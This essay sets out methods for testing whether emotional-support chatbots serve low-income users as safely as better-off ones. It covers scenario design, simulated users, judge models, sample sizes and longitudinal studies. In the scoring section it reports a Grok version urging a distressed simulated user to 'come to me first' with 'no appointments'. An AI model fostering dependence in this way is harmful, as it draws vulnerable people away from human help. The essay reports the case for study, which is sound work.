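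In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adjust their style to a writer's social position. They collected 3,677 Reddit posts and 1,094 YouTube captions, searching for communities and videos about poverty, benefits and frugality to represent lower status, and about hobbies such as golf and sailing to represent higher status. Four models, including GPT-5, completed each text from its first 25 words. The researchers compared the completions with the originals on 94 measures of style.

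The models adapted only slightly to the writer's style, and asking them to match it made little difference. Telling them the writer's status often made them exaggerate. When told the status, all four used shorter words for lower-status writers, and longer words for higher-status ones, than the real writers had used. In a smaller test, giving one model a longer sample of the text brought its style closer to that of higher-status writers than to that of lower-status ones.

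The study does not show that poorer users get worse support, because completing a Reddit post isn't the same as replying to someone in distress. It is also unclear how much a chatbot should adapt to a user's way of speaking. A reply in plain, concrete language may be easier to use in the middle of the night, but a chatbot that mirrors how a lonely person speaks may seem more like a friend and deepen that person's attachment to it.

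### Writing matched scenarios

A fair test should start with real messages. Researchers could recruit people across the range of income, education and insurance and pay them to donate conversations about stress or loneliness. They would have to seek out people at both ends of that range. The 2025 survey by Bassignana and colleagues recruited 380 people from the lower and upper groups because most earlier participants had placed themselves in the middle.

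Without such recruitment, even a large collection contains few messages from poor people. Amat-Lefort and colleagues collected 731 real prompts for emotional support in six languages. If people on every rung contributed the same number of prompts on average, only about 40 came from the lowest three rungs. The team was right to ask participants to remove personal details for privacy, but this may have removed some clues to social position that a test would need.

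The next step is to turn these messages into scenarios that differ only in social cues. Suppose that someone writes at night about dreading the next shift and hints at suicide. Testers could vary three things:

| Cue | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Night shifts in a warehouse | Analyst at a bank |
| Access to care | Cannot afford a therapist | Sees a therapist on Friday |
| Style | Longer and more concrete | Shorter and more abstract |

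Combining the three cues gives eight versions of the same conversation, so testers can work out which cue changed the reply. If they compared only a poor warehouse worker with a rich analyst, a difference in the replies could come from any of the three cues.

Some differences in the replies are desirable. A user's job should not affect whether the chatbot notices a hint of suicide, but their access to care should affect what help it suggests. Testers therefore have to choose a standard of fairness and write down what counts as a failure in each version of the prompt before they score the replies.

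Matching is harder as the conversation continues. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues let their simulated users adapt to what the chatbot said, so a gap between the teenage and adult versions could reflect both the change of age and the different conversation that followed. One solution is to run each scenario twice, first with every user message fixed in advance to isolate the cue, and then with a simulated user who responds freely, which is closer to real use.

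### Long conversations and every version of the product

Testing has to continue well beyond the first few messages. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots equally personal messages after different conversations, including some in which the user had gradually opened up and others in which the user had been deeply personal throughout. The replies could differ, especially in whether the chatbot accepted or challenged how the user saw things. The differences depended mainly on how much the user had already disclosed, and they often lasted for several turns after the user returned to small talk.

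This could produce unequal treatment even if the chatbot doesn't respond to social class. If the worker confides in a chatbot every night because nobody else is awake, while the analyst does so once a month, the worker builds up a much longer history. The chatbot might then challenge the worker less often, or more often, than it challenges the analyst. Kwok and colleagues did not test this, but if it happens, short tests could find a chatbot equally safe for two groups when it would not be after months of real use.

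OpenAI's offline tests for emotional reliance already use long conversations. According to the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), these conversations usually include bad replies from earlier models, which test whether the new model continues in the same way. Singh and colleagues note that real cases of harm often developed over months of daily use, so their test of 12 exchanges probably underestimates the problem.

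Testers should also use both the free and paid versions of each product. OpenAI runs its safety tests with models at their lowest reasoning settings, because these account for the vast majority of usage. This is sensible because testing only the most powerful setting could miss what most people get. But it runs many of its tests on the model alone, without the additional safeguards in the finished product. Memory, message limits and ads can also differ between plans. An outside tester would have to open ordinary accounts on each plan and run the same scenarios through the app.

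### Simulated poor users can be stereotypes

Most of these tests use language models to play the user, because testing with real people is expensive and nobody should expose a suicidal person to a chatbot that might fail. But models tend to exaggerate the people they play, which makes this method risky when the user is meant to be poor. A model told to play a "low-income user" may use short words, make spelling mistakes and mention debt in every message, while many real low-income users have degrees, write carefully or never mention money.

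Testing a chatbot on caricatures of poor users can mislead in either direction. The chatbot might respond badly to the caricatures but treat real poor users well, so the company would fix a problem that didn't exist. Or it might easily recognise the exaggerated distress but miss the distress that real people express less openly. In the 2026 study by Bassignana and colleagues, two of the four models got some differences backwards. They wrote less when imitating lower-status writers than when imitating higher-status ones, whereas real lower-status writers wrote more.

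Testers can reduce this risk by giving the simulator real messages to imitate rather than a label. They should also ask people with low incomes to read a mix of real and simulated conversations and say which are which. If these readers can easily pick out the simulated ones, the test isn't ready. They could also point out what the simulated conversations lack, such as the shame of asking for help or the habit of joking about money.

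Another approach is to have real people talk to the chatbot. In *AttuneBench* (2026), participants chatted with a model and annotated each turn, and the researchers then scored other models by how well they matched those annotations. If a similar study recruited participants at every income level, each group could say which replies had helped. This method would suit everyday stress better than crises.

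### Scoring the replies

Language models usually score the replies too, and different models can give different scores. In Singh and colleagues' study, two judge models ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order, but their scores led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons of escalating conversations with ordinary ones. One judge gave the lowest score to 52.4% of replies and the other to 8.9%. A comparison between income groups depends on the size of a difference, which can be unreliable even when the ranking of chatbots is reliable.

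A judge may also be biased against one group. If people of lower status do say "hi" and "thank you" more often, a judge that mistakes politeness for attachment will rate them as more dependent. Sharma and colleagues' instructions for rating Claude conversations guard against this. Under them, calling the AI a friend, thanking it or consulting it about many parts of life does not count as dependence if the person still functions independently.

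Human experts should check a sample of the automated judge's verdicts from each group. Most experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had them review. An overall figure like this doesn't show whether agreement differs between groups, and it could be 90% for one group and 60% for another.

Scoring replies, even perfectly, doesn't measure what happens to users afterwards. A version of Grok tested by Singh and colleagues told a simulated user to "come to me first" because it was always there, with "no appointments". If it said this to everyone, a comparison of replies would find no inequality, but the promise would probably persuade a worker who can't get an appointment more than an analyst who already has one. Testers therefore need to follow real users and ask whether they reached help, slept, saw friends and could stop using the chatbot when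 they wanted to.

### How many conversations a test needs

The size of the test depends on how rare failures are and how small a difference it should detect. A common formula for the number of conversations needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two groups. The 1.96 means that if the groups were equal, the test would wrongly show a difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that exists.

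For failure rates of 2% and 3%, the part in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0291, or 0.0487. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.01² gives about 3,800 conversations per group. For rates of 10% and 15%, the same steps give about 680. One group's failure rate is 1.5 times the other's in both cases, but each conversation provides less information when failures are rarer.

| Failure rates | Conversations needed per group |
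|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 |
| 0.2% and 0.3% | 39,000 |

The conversations must also be independent. Five runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than five separate scenarios. If the correlation between runs is 0.2, the test needs 1.8 times as many conversations, or about 6,900 per group to distinguish rates of 2% and 3%. Using the same scenarios for both groups can offset much of this increase, because a hard scenario then affects both groups' results.

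Errors by the judge further increase the number of conversations needed. Suppose a judge misses 10% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good conversations. True failure rates of 2% and 3% would appear as 6.7% and 7.6%, and detecting the difference would take about 14,400 conversations per group. Improving the judge may be cheaper than running four times as many conversations.

Existing tests are too small for detailed comparisons. Singh and colleagues ran 200 conversations per character, spread over eight models and five conditions. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran 48,540 conversations, but only three per measure for each age group and model. That is enough to compare teenagers with adults across hundreds of measures, but not to tell whether a particular model encourages dependence more in one group than in another.

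Chatbots fail more often in deliberately difficult conversations, so a test that uses them can detect a difference between groups with a smaller sample. OpenAI builds its tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A gap between income groups on such a test would be a reason to investigate, but the gap in everyday conversations could be larger or smaller.

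Measuring everyday use is harder. OpenAI also estimates how often its models break its rules, using a sample that resembles real traffic, with users' identities removed. But when it compared GPT-5.1 with earlier models during A/B tests, the results for emotional reliance had wide error bars because bad replies were very rare and the tests were fairly small. OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, small changes in how it counts them can noticeably alter the result. Dividing the same data by income would make each estimate even less certain.

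Reports should give each group's failure rate with its margin of error, and highlight the worst. Testers should choose the groups in advance, because the worst of many groups can look bad by chance. If ten groups all had a true failure rate of 2% and each had 500 conversations, the highest measured rate would typically be about 3%. A company could retest that group with new conversations before concluding that its chatbot is less safe for them.

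### Linking chats to neighbourhoods

Developers have more than enough conversations for this test, but they usually don't know users' incomes. They could use location as a proxy, since many governments rank small areas by deprivation, combining figures such as income, employment and health. A company could sort consenting users into fifths of the population by how deprived their area is, delete their addresses, and publish the failure rate for each fifth. Log studies have already used secure systems that release only grouped results.

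The main scientific problem with using area deprivation to identify poor users is that poor and rich people often live in the same area. Suppose that half of users in deprived areas are poor, compared with 15% elsewhere, and that the chatbot fails 3% of poor users and 2% of others. The failure rate would then be 2.5% in deprived areas and 2.15% elsewhere. Comparing areas would shrink the gap from 1 percentage point to 0.35, and detecting it would take about 29,000 users in each group. A large company could study that many users, but a university team collecting donated chats could not.

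Matching chats to users' neighbourhoods also poses a serious privacy risk. A record that combines a neighbourhood with messages about debt, illness or suicide could identify someone even without a name, especially in a village. Free users may never have given an address, so the company would have to ask for one or estimate their location from their internet connection, and might keep the information for other purposes. An independent body could do the matching instead, so that the company never learned which users lived in deprived areas and the researchers never saw the chats. Users should be able to refuse without losing any features.

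### Following low-income users over time

Studies that recruit low-income people directly don't have to guess income from location. Researchers could find participants through community clinics, food banks, housing associations and employers with night shifts instead of online panels. They should pay participants for their time and mobile data, and allow interviews by phone or outside working hours.

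A study comparing chatbot safety across groups would ask participants at the start about their income, education, insurance, distress and available support, then follow them for at least several months. Recruiting poorer and better-off users with similar distress and habits would let researchers directly compare the groups' susceptibility to harm. Researchers should record lack of support separately from dependence to avoid counting it twice.

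Dropout can ruin the comparison between groups. The year-long study of Character.AI users lost more than half of its participants. To detect a difference between dependence rates of 10% in one group and 15% in the other, researchers would need about 680 people per group at the end of the study. If 40% dropped out, they would have to recruit more than 1,100 per group. They would also need to find out why people left, because those who lost a phone contract or a home may have been among the people relying on the chatbot most.
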